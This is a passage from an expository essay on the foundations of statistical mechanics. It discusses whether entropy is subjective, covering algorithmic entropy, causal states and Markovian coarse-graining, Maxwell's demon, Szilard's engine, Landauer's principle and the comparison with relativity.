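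This suggests a way to say that a gas has high entropy without choosing a particular description. Schindler and colleagues say that a coarse measurement not chosen to suit the microstate would give a high entropy. There is always some measurement that gives a low entropy, such as one that tests whether the gas is in the exact microstate it is in, but they say that such measurements are special and may be hard to carry out. They call this part of their work speculative, and it rests on simulations rather than a theorem.

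They also suggest a way to make the idea more precise. Boltzmann's description of a gas records how many particles have each combination of position and velocity, but not which particles they are. If the entropy is high under this description, then by the theorem about refinement it is high under any coarser one, such as the distribution of speeds alone. This covers a large family of descriptions, but not all of them. Jaynes's whifnium piston, for example, distinguishes atoms by a property other than position and velocity. Schindler and colleagues cite whifnium and conclude that which measurements count as "reasonable" depends on the observer, because someone who can detect hidden order may be able to use it.

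*Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics* (2025) makes the related point that any instrument is coarse compared with a more precise one. In *Quantum Stochastic Thermodynamics of Macroscopic Systems*, Rignon-Bret and Elouard (2026) don't expect every coarse-graining to obey the usual laws, and say that the system's microscopic dynamics determine which ones do.

### The length of the shortest description

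Another approach avoids choosing macrovariables in advance. The *algorithmic entropy* of a microstate is roughly the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints a description of it. A row of a million coins that alternate between heads and tails has low algorithmic entropy, because a short program can print the pattern. For a typical sequence of a million tosses, no program that prints the sequence is much shorter than the sequence itself.

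Charles Bennett gave a physical reason for this definition, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes. A computer memory that holds the first trillion binary digits of π can serve as fuel. To use it, a machine can:

1. run a short program that calculates the digits and stores a second copy;
2. use the copy to reset the original memory to zeros, which is reversible because the two are identical;
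3. run the program backwards to remove the copy and all its intermediate results.

The memory is now blank. As its bits become random again, the machine can draw heat from its surroundings and turn it into work, up to kT ln 2 for each bit. A trillion bits at 300 kelvin can yield about 3 billionths of a joule. If the memory had been full of random digits, the machine would have had no short program to run. The Gibbs entropy doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it is zero in both if we know exactly what the memory holds.

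Zurek's *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy* (1989) applies the idea to physical systems, defining a microstate's algorithmic randomness as the length of the shortest message that specifies it to an assumed resolution. Zurek proposes that physical entropy is the sum of the information an observer lacks and the algorithmic content of the data they already have. Under this definition, reading 100 fairly tossed coins doesn't usually lower the entropy, because the observer's uncertainty falls from 100 bits to zero but the shortest record of the result is about 100 bits long. If the coins all land heads, the record can be much shorter, so the entropy does fall. Similarly, someone who knew the state of every molecule in Yudkowsky's glass of hot water would need a record containing about as much entropy as the water.

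Zurek's definition still refers to what an observer has measured. To remove this dependence, Péter Gács divided phase space into fixed cells and defined the entropy of cell x as

S(x) = K(x) + log V(x)

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that identifies the cell and V(x) is the cell's volume. If the cells are ordinary macrostates, K is tiny. Ebtekar and Hutter estimate that a hundred macrovariables, each written to a dozen figures, take only a few thousand bits, so S is practically the Boltzmann entropy. If the cells are very small and all the same size, V is a constant and nearly all the entropy comes from K.

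With small cells, the shortest program uses any order present. Consider a million coins with 80% heads in one half and 20% in the other. If we recorded only the total number of heads, the Boltzmann entropy would be almost a million bits. But a program can state the two proportions in a few dozen bits and then specify the actual sequence with about 722,000 more. The algorithmic entropy can't be much higher than that, whether or not anyone thought of counting the halves separately. In general, the Boltzmann entropy plus the length of the macrostate's description is an upper limit on the algorithmic entropy. The two entropies nearly agree for most microstates in any macrostate that has a short description.

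Ebtekar and Hutter also derive a second law for single states. In their model, the probability that entropy falls by more than 1,000 bits plus a small constant is less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. They assume that, given the present cell, the probabilities of future cells don't depend on earlier ones, so the result applies between any two times rather than only from a special beginning. Whether real systems have cells like this depends on their dynamics.

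Nobody can calculate K exactly in general. Compressing a description gives an upper limit on K, and *Thermodynamic Entropy as Information* (2025) uses this to estimate the information in microstates of condensed matter. But no method can prove large lower limits for particular descriptions. If one could, a short program could search for a description that provably needs a million bits and print it, contradicting the proof. Ebtekar and Hutter think thermodynamics depends on this limitation. If a short program could find a state of provably high entropy, a machine could use it to erase that state, as in Bennett's procedure, and the second law would fail.

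K also depends on the computer that runs the program, but changing computers alters K by at most the length of a program that translates between them. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that even a 12-gigabyte translator would change the entropy by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, far too little to matter for a cup of coffee. This guarantee does not cover a computer designed to print the microstate of one particular cup at a single command. Ebtekar and Hutter rule out such machines by requiring a small, physically realistic processor, and they hope to show in later work that the laws of nature determine which descriptions are simple.

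Jaynes would probably ask what the description has to include. If each cell records only the positions and momenta of the argon atoms, mixing A1 with A2 doesn't raise the entropy. If it also records which kind each atom is, the starting arrangement can be described in a few words, as A1 on the left and A2 on the right. After mixing, the description needs about one more bit for every atom, which is the usual entropy of mixing. The algorithmic entropy gives the informed chemist's answer even if nobody has discovered whifnium, as long as the cells record which kind each atom is.

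An objectivist can insist on defining the cells by every physical property, known or unknown. The argon would then have an entropy independent of anyone's knowledge, and that entropy would limit the work a machine could extract if it could detect every difference and find every pattern. Chemists without whifnium would still need the older entropy to predict what their equipment can do.

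## Do the dynamics pick out the right macrostates?

Jaynes let experimenters choose their macrovariables freely, but in his 1992 paper on gas mixing he added that the second law will hold for a chosen set of variables if they have "experimentally reproducible connections like an equation of state". An equation of state is a formula such as pV = nRT, which gives the pressure of an ideal gas from its amount, volume and temperature.

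Some sets of variables fail this condition. Suppose a physicist records the temperature of an iron bar and the magnetic field around it. At the same temperature and field, the bar can have quite different magnetisations, depending on which fields the physicist applied earlier. If the physicist also records the magnetisation, the three variables are enough to predict the bar's response without knowing its history. The first two were inadequate because of how iron behaves, whatever the physicist believed or preferred. This suggests limiting the freedom that Jaynes allowed by accepting only macrostates that have laws of their own.

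### Causal states

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and the physicist Cristopher Moore turn this idea into a procedure. An observer starts with the quantities they can measure and want to predict. If earlier readings help to predict the next one even when the present reading is known, the present reading leaves something out. The observer then looks for another variable and uses it to divide the macrostates more finely. They stop when the present macrostate predicts the future as well as the whole past does. A coarse-graining with this property is a *Markovian partition*, after the mathematician Andrei Markov.

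To show that this search has a definite end, Shalizi and Moore define *causal states*. Call the record of all readings up to the present a history. Two histories belong to the same causal state if and only if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2)

Any other method of prediction also sorts histories into classes, because it treats some of them as equivalent. A method is "prescient" if knowing the class gives as much information about the future as knowing the complete history. Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved the following in 2001:

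1. The causal states are prescient.
2. Any other prescient classification only subdivides the causal states, except perhaps for a set of histories with probability zero. The causal states are therefore the coarsest prescient classification.
3. Specifying the causal state takes less information than specifying the class in any other prescient classification.

The causal states also form a Markov process, so the present one predicts later ones as well as the whole sequence does.

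The resulting set of classes is unique, but there may be several ways to label the classes. For example, if someone already measures the pressure and volume of an ideal gas, they can add either its temperature or its number of molecules and get the same macrostates.

Sometimes the observer should merge macrostates instead of dividing them. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals look the same when turned end to end. Someone who recorded which end pointed up would be recording pure chance, so the causal states omit this distinction. In an extreme case, where someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, there is only one causal state, because the molecules move so much between readings that no reading helps predict the next.

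The subjective part of the account is the observer's choice of what to measure and how often. The dynamics then determine the causal states, regardless of the observer's preferences. Shalizi and Moore conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions". A hydrodynamic description gives a fluid's density and velocity at each point, while a thermodynamic one gives only totals for the whole container. Both can be Markovian, and they coexist because people use them to predict different things.

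### Three groupings out of fifteen

A small example shows how much the dynamics settle. A system has four microstates, and at each step it moves according to these probabilities:

| Present microstate | Next a1 | Next a2 | Next b1 | Next b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| b1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| b2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Suppose an instrument shows only the letter. From a1, the chance that the next letter is "a" is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, and from a2 it is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. From b1 or b2, the chance of another "b" is 0.8. Someone who knows only the present letter can therefore predict the next one as well as someone who knows the microstate, and earlier letters don't help. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, gives the general test, which comes from John Kemeny and Laurie Snell. A grouping is Markovian for every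 starting distribution if and only if microstates in the same class always have the same probability of moving to any given class.

A second instrument shows only the number, so it groups a1 with b1 and a2 with b2. This grouping fails the test because the chance that the next reading is 1 is 20% from a1 but 50% from b1. After the system has run for a long time, the chance of another 1 is 28% if the last two readings were 2 and then 1, but 37% if both were 1, because two 1s in a row make b1 more likely. Each further 1 changes the forecast by a smaller amount, so an observer with only this instrument needs infinitely many causal states. An observer who could also see the letter would need only four.

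Only three of the 15 ways to group four microstates pass the test. They are the grouping by letter, the finest partition, in which each microstate has its own class, and the partition that puts all four in one class. The last two pass whatever the probabilities are, because a full description of the microstate leaves nothing out, and a system with only one class is always correctly predicted to stay in it. The dynamics exclude 12 groupings but do not choose among the other three. We can reject the one-class partition for failing to predict the letters only if we have already decided that we want to predict letters.

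The coin tray has the same problem. Suppose that at each step somebody picks one of the 100 coins at random and turns it over. If there are k heads, the chance that the number of heads falls is k/100, whichever coins show heads, so the total number of heads is Markovian. The pair of head counts for the two halves is Markovian too, and so is the full list of which coins show heads. These three descriptions gave the same tray three different entropies, and the dynamics permit all of them. The dynamics do exclude some descriptions, such as a record only of whether most of the coins are heads. A tray with 51 heads could lose its majority at the next step but a tray with 60 could not, so knowing only that most are heads is not enough to determine the chance of losing the majority.

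Chakraborty works through the same mathematics with balls that move between two urns. Because the rule treats every ball alike, the probabilities of later counts in an urn depend only on the current count. For 100 balls or coins, the count carries on average only about 4.4 of the 100 bits in the microstate, and the other bits would not improve a forecast of later counts.

Shalizi and Moore also suggest comparing descriptions by their efficiency, the fraction of the information in the present state that helps to predict the future. For a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of them, or 87%, help to predict its future when someone measures it every millisecond. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only about half of them help to predict the future even from one nanosecond to the next. The macroscopic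 description is therefore more efficient. In the four-state example, though, the letters are only slightly more efficient, at 40% compared with 39%. Greater efficiency also doesn't help someone predict a detail that the description omits.

### Why energy and momentum survive

Collisions in a gas soon erase most of what an observer might record. In *Quasiclassical Coarse Graining and Thermodynamic Entropy*, Gell-Mann and Hartle explain why a few quantities last longer. They divide a box into cells, each large enough to hold many particles, and follow the energy, momentum and number of particles in each cell. Collisions inside a cell can't change these totals, which change only through exchange with neighbouring cells. By contrast, a single collision can change the number of molecules moving faster than 500 metres per second.

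The exchange between cells is slow. A molecule of air collides several billion times a second, while heat takes a second or so to diffuse across a centimetre. A cell that size therefore reaches local equilibrium long before it has exchanged much energy with its neighbours. Its pressure and viscosity then depend only on the conserved quantities, so physicists can predict those quantities using equations that contain no other variables. The Navier–Stokes equation for fluid flow is an example.

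The four-state system shows why slowness helps. Suppose we change the probabilities so that the system rarely leaves the "a" states, with a chance of 0.001 per step from a1 and 0.003 from a2. Strictly, the letters are no longer Markovian, because the chance of leaving depends on the microstate. But the system still switches between a1 and a2 every step or two, and it usually visits both hundreds of times before it leaves. Its average chance of leaving soon settles at about 0.002 per step, whichever of the two it started in. The letter therefore follows its own law to a very good approximation, because the 1 or 2 changes much faster than the letter does. Other quantities that change slowly without being exactly conserved can serve as macroscopic variables for the same reason.

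Robertson (2021) points out in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?* that independence from lower-level detail is a matter of degree. Few macrovariables of real systems would pass Kemeny and Snell's test exactly. Someone therefore has to decide how accurate the predictions must be and how long they must hold, because the dynamics don't determine these standards.

Gell-Mann and Hartle also recover the usual entropy of chemistry and physics from the conserved quantities, by fixing the average total energy, momentum and particle number and then maximising the entropy as Jaynes did. This may partly explain why temperature is a good macrovariable for almost every substance, a question that Shalizi and Moore leave open. Energy is conserved in all of these substances, and temperature governs its exchange.

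Gell-Mann and Hartle make a stronger claim for objectivity than Shalizi and Moore. They hold that the most detailed descriptions of this kind are "not a matter of our choice" but a feature of the universe. Yet they leave open whether quantum mechanics allows other, incompatible descriptions that predict just as well. If it does, conservation explains why the familiar variables work but doesn't show that they are the only ones that would.

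Jaynes's two kinds of argon show that conservation does not settle which macrovariables to use. Collisions never turn A1 into A2, so the amount of each kind in a cell changes only by slow diffusion, which makes it an excellent macrovariable. But in an ordinary container, the argon's density, momentum and energy evolve in the same way however the two kinds are arranged. A description that ignores the difference is therefore also Markovian, so both chemists' choices of variables meet that criterion.

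The older description fails once the container has a whifnium piston, because we can't use it to predict whether the piston will move. Whether a set of variables has its own laws depends on both the gas and what it is in contact with.

### Is irreversibility an artefact of smoothing?

Physicists often derive irreversible equations by coarse-graining reversible ones, and critics suspect that the irreversibility comes from the coarse-graining. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, defends a method that the physicist Robert Zwanzig introduced and that others later developed:

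1. Describe the system by a probability distribution over its microstates, which evolves reversibly.
2. Divide the information in the distribution into a relevant and an irrelevant part. For a gas, the relevant part might be the probabilities for a single molecule, and the irrelevant part the correlations between molecules.
3. Rewrite the exact equation as one for the relevant part. It now contains a term for the irrelevant part at the start and another for the past of the relevant part.
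4. Assume that the irrelevant part is zero at the start, and that the influence of the past fades before the relevant part has changed much. Both extra terms then drop out.

In the final equation, the rate of change of the relevant part depends only on its present value. Robertson calls such an equation autonomous. Equations of this form describe radioactive decay, diffusion and the approach of a dilute gas to equilibrium. Te Vrugt (2021) argues that their success in predicting the approach to equilibrium suggests that coarse-graining has some value, despite the philosophical objections.

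The final equation gives the same result as a calculation that evolves the distribution for a moment, discards the irrelevant part, and repeats. Critics say that each repetition slightly falsifies the distribution and slightly raises its entropy, so the overall increase is an illusion. Robertson replies that we can instead evolve the full distribution with the exact laws and coarse-grain once, at the end. If both methods give the same relevant part, the repeated coarse-graining can't have produced the increase. When coins changed places between the two halves of the tray, for example, coarse-graining once at the end was enough to raise the entropy.

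In the four-state system with its original probabilities, the routes can agree under one grouping and disagree under another. Suppose the system starts with equal probability in a1 and a2, and we group by letter. After two steps, the chance that the letter is "a" is 83%, whether or not we spread the probability evenly within each letter after the first step. Now suppose it starts with equal probability in a1 and b1, and we group by number. The chance that the number is 1 after two steps is 56% by the exact calculation, but 54.5% if we spread the probability evenly within each number after the first step. The letter example has the kind of compatibility between states and dynamics that *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) calls the basic requirement for a macroscopic dynamical description.

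Robertson argues that coarse-graining omits information without asserting anything false, so a single act of smoothing does not distort the truth. Ignoring friction is different, because physicists can improve their predictions by adding it back. If they added the irrelevant part back to an autonomous equation, they would return to the exact equation and lose the simple regularity they had found.

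The other charge is that coarse-graining reflects human limitations, since people usually justify it by the imprecision of their instruments. Robertson thinks this justification is wrong. Physicists don't look up the resolution of a microscope before deriving an equation for a gas, and a measurable quantity doesn't necessarily have laws of its own. We could calculate the centre of mass of the population of Cambridge, but we would have to follow the individual people to predict where it will be tomorrow. Robertson's criterion is that a coarse-graining should lead to autonomous dynamics.

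This is a good answer to the complaint that physicists can divide phase space however they like. Jaynes objected that smoothing leaves the predictions for the macrovariables unchanged, but Robertson uses much the same agreement to justify it. The criterion still doesn't select a single coarse-graining, because cells of many different sizes can give the same large-scale laws.

The two routes disagree for Hahn's spins, because the second pulse uses correlations that coarse-graining throws away. Robertson accepts that the method doesn't apply there, and says only that "nature is kind" to explain why most systems are different. The method doesn't explain the direction of time either. Physicists smooth the distribution forwards in time because only the forward version works, so something like the Past Hypothesis is still needed.

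Robertson also grants that people's abilities affect which regularities they find and use. A creature small enough to handle single molecules might not see the second law as an obvious regularity. Robertson claims that statistical mechanics depends on human interests no more than other sciences do, which is weaker than claiming that it doesn't depend on them at all.

### Real patterns

Robertson draws on a more general version of the same idea from Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett, a philosopher, wanted to know in what sense beliefs are real, and began with simpler patterns. A computer prints 900 dots in ten rows, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make a row of black bars, but switches the color of some dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the computer switches a quarter of them, we can describe the bars briefly and then list the exceptions in about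 730 bits. If it switches half of them, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of them, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with different senses or interests might notice patterns that people miss, and those patterns would have existed before anyone noticed them.

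Some patterns also allow predictions. In the Game of Life, a computer simulation on a grid of square cells, each cell turns on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. A group of five cells called a glider reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. To find where it will be after 400 steps, we can count 100 squares along the diagonal instead of applying the rule to every cell. The shortcut fails if the glider hits something, but it saves a lot of work.

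Dennett also describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown finds a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown makes fewer errors but must calculate more for each bet. Brown says that Jones's pattern is an illusion, and Jones replies that an illusion would not have made so much money. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them is right, since both patterns are real and both people do better than chance. Which pattern is worth using depends on how much the errors cost and how much calculation the bettor can do.

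## Is dependence on an agent's means a kind of subjectivity?

Dennett's two bettors can only watch the dots, but an engineer can also push on a gas. In the 1870s Maxwell argued that the line between heat and work depends on what someone can control. He described available energy as energy people can direct as they choose, and dissipated energy as energy they can't get hold of, such as the energy of molecules in confused motion. He thought confusion exists only in relation to a mind. A neatly written notebook doesn't look confused to its owner or to someone who can't read, but it does to any other reader.

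Maxwell wrote that a being that could not use any of nature's energy would have no notion of dissipation, and neither would one that could follow every molecule and seize it at the right moment. The notion makes sense only to a being "in the intermediate stage", who can control some motions but not others.

### Maxwell's demon

Maxwell had already imagined a being, now known as Maxwell's demon, that could handle single molecules. In his *Theory of Heat* (1871), a wall with a small hole divides a vessel of air into two parts, A and B, at the same temperature. The being opens the hole only to let fast molecules pass from A to B and slow ones from B to A. B becomes hotter and A colder without any work, which violates the second law.

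Myrvold (2011), in *Statistical mechanics and thermodynamics*, argues that Maxwell used his demon to show that the second law holds as long as we deal with molecules only in bulk. Many writers have instead taken the demon to show that the law is only highly probable. But small temperature differences arise by chance without a demon, and a demon would make large ones almost certain. When Maxwell called the law "statistical", he was thinking of census officials, who sort people into groups instead of following individuals. The demon does what is "at present impossible to us", and Maxwell named no principle of physics that would stop people from learning to do the same.

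### Entropy for a given set of operations

Maxwell thought that the line between heat and work depends on an agent's means. If he was right, entropy also depends on those means, because we can't use Clausius's formula without saying which energy entered as heat.

Myrvold (2020), in *The Science of ΘΔᶜˢ*, makes this precise. (The symbols are Maxwell's shorthand for "thermo-dynamics".) We first choose a set M of operations, such as moving a piston or connecting a gas to a heat bath. The entropy difference between two states, a and b, is the highest total of heat divided by temperature that these operations can reach, or approach, in taking the system from a to b:

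S_M(a → b) = max Σ Q/T

When a gas doubles its volume through an open valve, the sum of heat absorbed divided by temperature is zero. With a slow piston, the sum approaches Nk ln 2, so that is the entropy difference. Adding operations to M can change this difference, as the whifnium pistons did for argon.

This definition also explains why the entropy of mixing doesn't shrink gradually as two gases become more alike. Myrvold compares the gases to immortal ants crawling up a hill one metre high. Any ant that moves, however slowly, eventually reaches the top, while an ant that stands still gains no height. Similar gases likewise take longer to separate, but the definition sets no time limit.

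For Myrvold, a visible difference between two gases matters thermodynamically only if some operation in M acts on them differently. Suppose two gases differ in colour, but none of the operations in M acts on them differently. Mixing them wastes no opportunity to get work, so on his view the thermodynamic state hasn't changed, even though anyone can see that the gases have mixed. Textbooks usually define thermodynamic states by macroscopic variables, which Myrvold replaces with variables that something can manipulate.

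The definition doesn't require a human agent. Climate scientists vary volcanic emissions in their models to find out what effect the emissions have, though nobody can control a volcano. We choose which variables to vary, but physics determines how the system responds. Myrvold thinks people call quantities like entropy subjective because they assume that everything is either a feature of a system's physical state alone or a matter of opinion, whereas on this account entropy is neither.

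Myrvold also answers Jaynes's complaint that coarse-grained entropy has no physical significance. When a gas expands in isolation, its Gibbs entropy doesn't change. But if the agent has only pistons and heat baths, the gas will respond exactly like one that has filled the container for years. Myrvold defines the coarse-grained entropy as the highest Gibbs entropy of any distribution that gives the same average heat and work under every operation in M. This entropy limits how much work the agent can get from the gas, so its rise measures a real loss of obtainable work.

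### Control theories and resource theories

A gas in equilibrium stays as it is until something acts on it. In *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, Wallace (2023) therefore treats thermodynamics as a control theory, which describes the changes an outside agent can and cannot bring about. A coarse-graining then leaves out the details that make no difference to any of the agent's operations.

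Suppose all N molecules of a gas are in the left half of a box. An agent who can quickly insert a partition can trap them there and then let them push it slowly back, which yields NkT ln 2 of work. An agent who can only move the outer walls slowly gains nothing from knowing where the molecules are. The first agent should assign the gas an entropy Nk ln 2 lower than the second agent does, because information lowers the entropy only if it concerns something the agent can control. Wallace says there is no fact about which entropy is correct independent of the operations available.

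In quantum physics, many researchers use a similar approach called a resource theory. As Robertson and Prunkl describe it, such a theory specifies:

- free states, which are available in unlimited supply, such as objects at the temperature of the room;
- allowed operations, which the agent can perform at no cost;
- resources, which are states the agent can't make from the free states with the allowed operations.

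The choice of allowed operations isn't arbitrary. *Fundamental work cost of quantum processes* (Faist and Renner, 2017) allows every operation that leaves a system in thermal equilibrium unchanged. If any other operation were also allowed, an agent could use it to make unlimited copies of a non-equilibrium state and extract unlimited work, so the theory would no longer limit what any agent could do.

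### Szilard's engine

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard described a demon that needs only one molecule and one bit of information. The molecule is in a box of volume V, which a heat bath keeps at temperature T. The engine works as follows:

1. A partition divides the box into equal halves.
2. A device records whether the molecule is on the left or the right.
3. The device puts a piston on the empty side and removes the partition.
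4. The molecule pushes the piston slowly to the end of the box, drawing heat from the bath.

The average pressure of one molecule in a volume v is kT/v, so the work is

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv from V/2 to V = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lifting one gram by a millimetre would take about 3.4 million billion such cycles. The device needs only a memory whose state matches the molecule's position and a mechanism that places the piston accordingly, so it doesn't need beliefs or a mind.

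The molecule ends where it started, and heat from a single bath has become work, but the memory still contains the record. To run the engine indefinitely with the same memory, the device must reset it, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit according to *Landauer's principle*, proposed by Rolf Landauer in 1961. The usual explanation is based on Liouville's theorem, which implies that a region of phase space can't shrink in volume. The reset takes a memory that may be in either of two states and puts it in one standard state. This halves the number of states available to the memory, so the number available to its surroundings must at least double. The entropy of the surroundings therefore rises by at least k ln 2, and the reset uses up all the work the engine produced.

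Wallace explains the engine without treating information as special. A blank memory in a known state has zero entropy, like an object at absolute zero. Anyone with a very cold object can run a heat engine between it and a warmer one. Measuring the molecule and acting on the result is a complicated way to run such an engine. It stops working when the memory is full, just as an ordinary heat engine stops when the cold object has warmed up.

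### Doubts about Landauer's principle

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton argue that proofs of Landauer's principle, where they are sound, assume the second law and so can't be used to defend that law against the demon. They also point out that some proposed demons contain nothing that processes information. Robertson and Prunkl agree with critics who fault some of the proofs for relying on very specific mechanisms.

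In 2011 Myrvold thought that Landauer's principle was a tautology on Maxwell's view. If dissipation means that energy has passed to motions we don't keep track of, then discarding a record is dissipation by definition, and we can't use the principle to work out which machines are possible. Myrvold has since published a proof of the principle that is meant to properly account for thermal fluctuations.

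*Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) argues that the demon must produce entropy when it measures, rather than when it erases its memory. It also denies that ignorance of a molecule's position counts as thermodynamic entropy, because Clausius's definition concerns only heat and temperature. But in the last step of Szilard's engine, the molecule draws kT ln 2 of heat from the bath, so by Clausius's formula its entropy rises by k ln 2. The molecule's position therefore matters to the entropy, at least when a piston can make use of it.

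### What no agent can do

Wallace separates two laws that textbooks often treat as one. The law that entropy never decreases depends on a coarse-graining, and someone with finer control can break it, as the experimenter with the whifnium pistons seemed to do.

Kelvin's and Clausius's older statements of the second law don't mention entropy. In Wallace's version, no process that can be repeated indefinitely extracts energy from a single heat bath, or moves heat from a colder bath to a hotter one without using energy. Wallace shows that this follows from reversible dynamics for every agent, including one who could perform any operation mechanics allows. A demon with a large blank memory could cool a gas for a while, but no agent could power an electricity grid indefinitely from the heat of the air alone.

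Myrvold considers a demon that can reverse the velocity of every molecule at once. For this demon, a gas that expands into an empty chamber gains no entropy, because the demon can send it back. Yet the demon's engines can't beat the Carnot limit, the greatest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work. That limit is 25% for an engine running between baths at 400 and 300 kelvin.

This corrects Maxwell, who thought that the second law holds only because we are clumsy. As Robertson and Prunkl point out, people can now manipulate individual molecules, but the maximum efficiency of engines hasn't changed. The limits still depend on an assumption about the heat bath. Wallace and Myrvold both represent it by a canonical distribution, but someone who knew its exact microstate and had complete control could extract energy from it. They could do this only once unless they learned the microstate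 of another bath, and recording that would fill more memory. Myrvold adds that the theory assumes heat baths and doesn't explain how systems come to behave like them.

### Does "relative" mean "subjective"?

Robertson and Prunkl compare entropy with time in special relativity. Suppose a lamp on a spaceship flashes twice, one second apart by the ship's clock, as the ship passes the Earth at 60% of the speed of light. In the Earth's frame, the flashes are 1.25 seconds apart. The time between them depends on the frame, but everyone agrees that it is 1 second in the ship's frame and 1.25 seconds in the Earth's. Similarly, chemists with and without whifnium can agree on the entropy of mixing relative to each set of tools.

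Faist and Renner, by contrast, say their framework treats thermodynamics as "a subjective theory", because different observers can describe the same system differently. Part of this disagreement is about words, since they don't claim that an observer can choose the result of an experiment. But they often describe the difference between observers as one of knowledge, even though their demon, who knows everything about a gas, must also operate a trapdoor to get work from it.

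Nozick's account of objectivity is a more serious challenge. On a strict reading, a quantity is objective if it stays the same under certain transformations, and his model is the change from one reference frame to another. In the spaceship example, the quantity that stays the same is the square of the time between the flashes, in seconds, minus the square of the distance between them, in light-seconds. In the ship's frame, the flashes happen one second apart at the same place, so this difference is 1² − 0² = 1. In the Earth's frame, they are 1.25 seconds and 0.75 light-seconds apart, and 1.25² − 0.75² is also 1. By Nozick's standard, this difference is more objective than the time alone, and an entropy that varies with the agent's tools is less objective than a quantity that doesn't.

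Robertson and Prunkl reply that stating the invariant combination of time and distance conveys the same facts as stating the time and distance in a named frame. This isn't quite right, since we can calculate the combination from the time and distance but not the other way round. The correction helps their case, though, because the statement about a particular frame still contains everything in the invariant one. They conclude that frame-dependent quantities are less fundamental but no less objective.

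They add that nobody regards thermodynamics as fundamental, at least in one sense of the word, but *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) had defended the view that it is. It argues that a resource theory could be fundamental, and that Myrvold reaches the opposite conclusion only by removing from thermodynamics the principle that isolated systems settle into equilibrium. Whichever side is right, a theory can be less fundamental, as biology is, without being a matter of opinion.

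### Relations without an observer

Robertson and Prunkl also try to remove the observer from Maxwell's distinction between heat and work. In quantum mechanics, one can divide the change in a system's average energy into two parts. The part that comes from changing external conditions, such as a field, plays the role of work, and the part that comes from interaction with the environment plays the role of heat. The probabilities involved are as objective as any in physics.

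Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, argue that thermodynamics seems subjective because its concepts are relational, and that those who appeal to quantum probabilities have misidentified the cause. Even if quantum probabilities are objective, the quantum definition of heat still requires a boundary between system and environment.

Maxwell's "available energy" is a relation that doesn't depend on an observer or on what anyone knows. According to Myrvold, Maxwell meant the work obtainable from a body with the help of a heat bath at a given temperature, so it depends on both the body and the bath. A kilogram of iron at 400 kelvin can yield at most about 6,200 joules of work in surroundings at 300 kelvin, about 10,200 at 273 kelvin, and none at 400 kelvin.

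Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier propose replacing the choice between "objective" and "subjective" with a finer classification that includes the epistemic (concerned with knowledge), the relational and the means-relative. They support their argument with *passivity*. As *The geometry of passivity for quantum systems* explains, a system is passive if nobody can extract mechanical energy from it reversibly. In a passive state, a higher energy level is never more probable than a lower one, since otherwise an agent could swap their probabilities and extract energy.

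We can see how passivity leads to thermal equilibrium using the molecule from the maximum entropy example, which has an energy of 0, 1 or 2 units. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. One such molecule is passive, and so is a pair, but three are not. There is a one-in-eight chance that all three have one unit each, for a total of 3 units. The arrangement in which one molecule has two units and the others have none totals only 2 units, and it never occurs because no molecule ever has two units. Exchanging these two arrangements therefore yields an eighth of a unit of energy on average.

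Wiesław Pusz and Stanisław Woronowicz proved in 1978 that only the canonical distribution remains passive however many copies an agent has. Jaynes had rejected the 0.5, 0.5, 0 distribution because using it meant assuming something we didn't know. Passivity rules it out as a thermal equilibrium distribution because a machine could get work from enough copies, whatever anyone knows.

### Where the comparison with relativity fails

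In relativity, measured times and lengths vary from frame to frame while the laws of physics stay the same. *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics* finds a similar pattern for instruments of limited precision. It groups energy levels that an instrument can't tell apart and assigns a single energy to all the levels in a group, chosen so that the group keeps its correct share of the probability in thermal equilibrium. For two levels kT apart, that energy is 0.38kT above the lower one.

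A less precise instrument can give a different value for the work, and can even make an irreversible process look reversible. Yet at every level of precision, the average work needed to go from one thermal state to another is at least the difference in free energy. This limit holds partly because the energy assigned to each group has to be consistent with the second law. Still, observers who disagree about the work and entropy can use the same equations.

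The comparison fails when one observer tries to work out what another would find. Given the ship's speed, someone on Earth can convert 1.25 seconds and 0.75 light-seconds into the ship's time and distance, and someone on the ship can convert them back without losing any information. In the coin example, someone who has counted 40 heads in one half of the tray and 10 in the other can work out that the total is 50, but someone who knows only the total can't recover the two counts.

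Faist and Renner provide a *recovery map* from the coarse description to the fine one, but they call its result a "best guess". For the coins, a natural recovery map would give equal probability to every list with 50 heads. The chance of finding 40 heads in the first half, as there actually are, would then be only about one in a billion. Robertson and Prunkl cite these maps as a way to switch between observers, but only the step from the finer description to the coarser one is certain to give the right answer.

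Faist and Renner test whether a coarse observer can rely on the laws of thermodynamics by checking how well a recovery map restores the fine description from the coarse one. If the map restores all of it, both observers will agree about which processes are possible. If a demon has extra information in its memory that the map can't restore, the coarse observer may see an apparent violation of the second law. The comparison with relativity therefore works best when the finer observer has no useful extra information.

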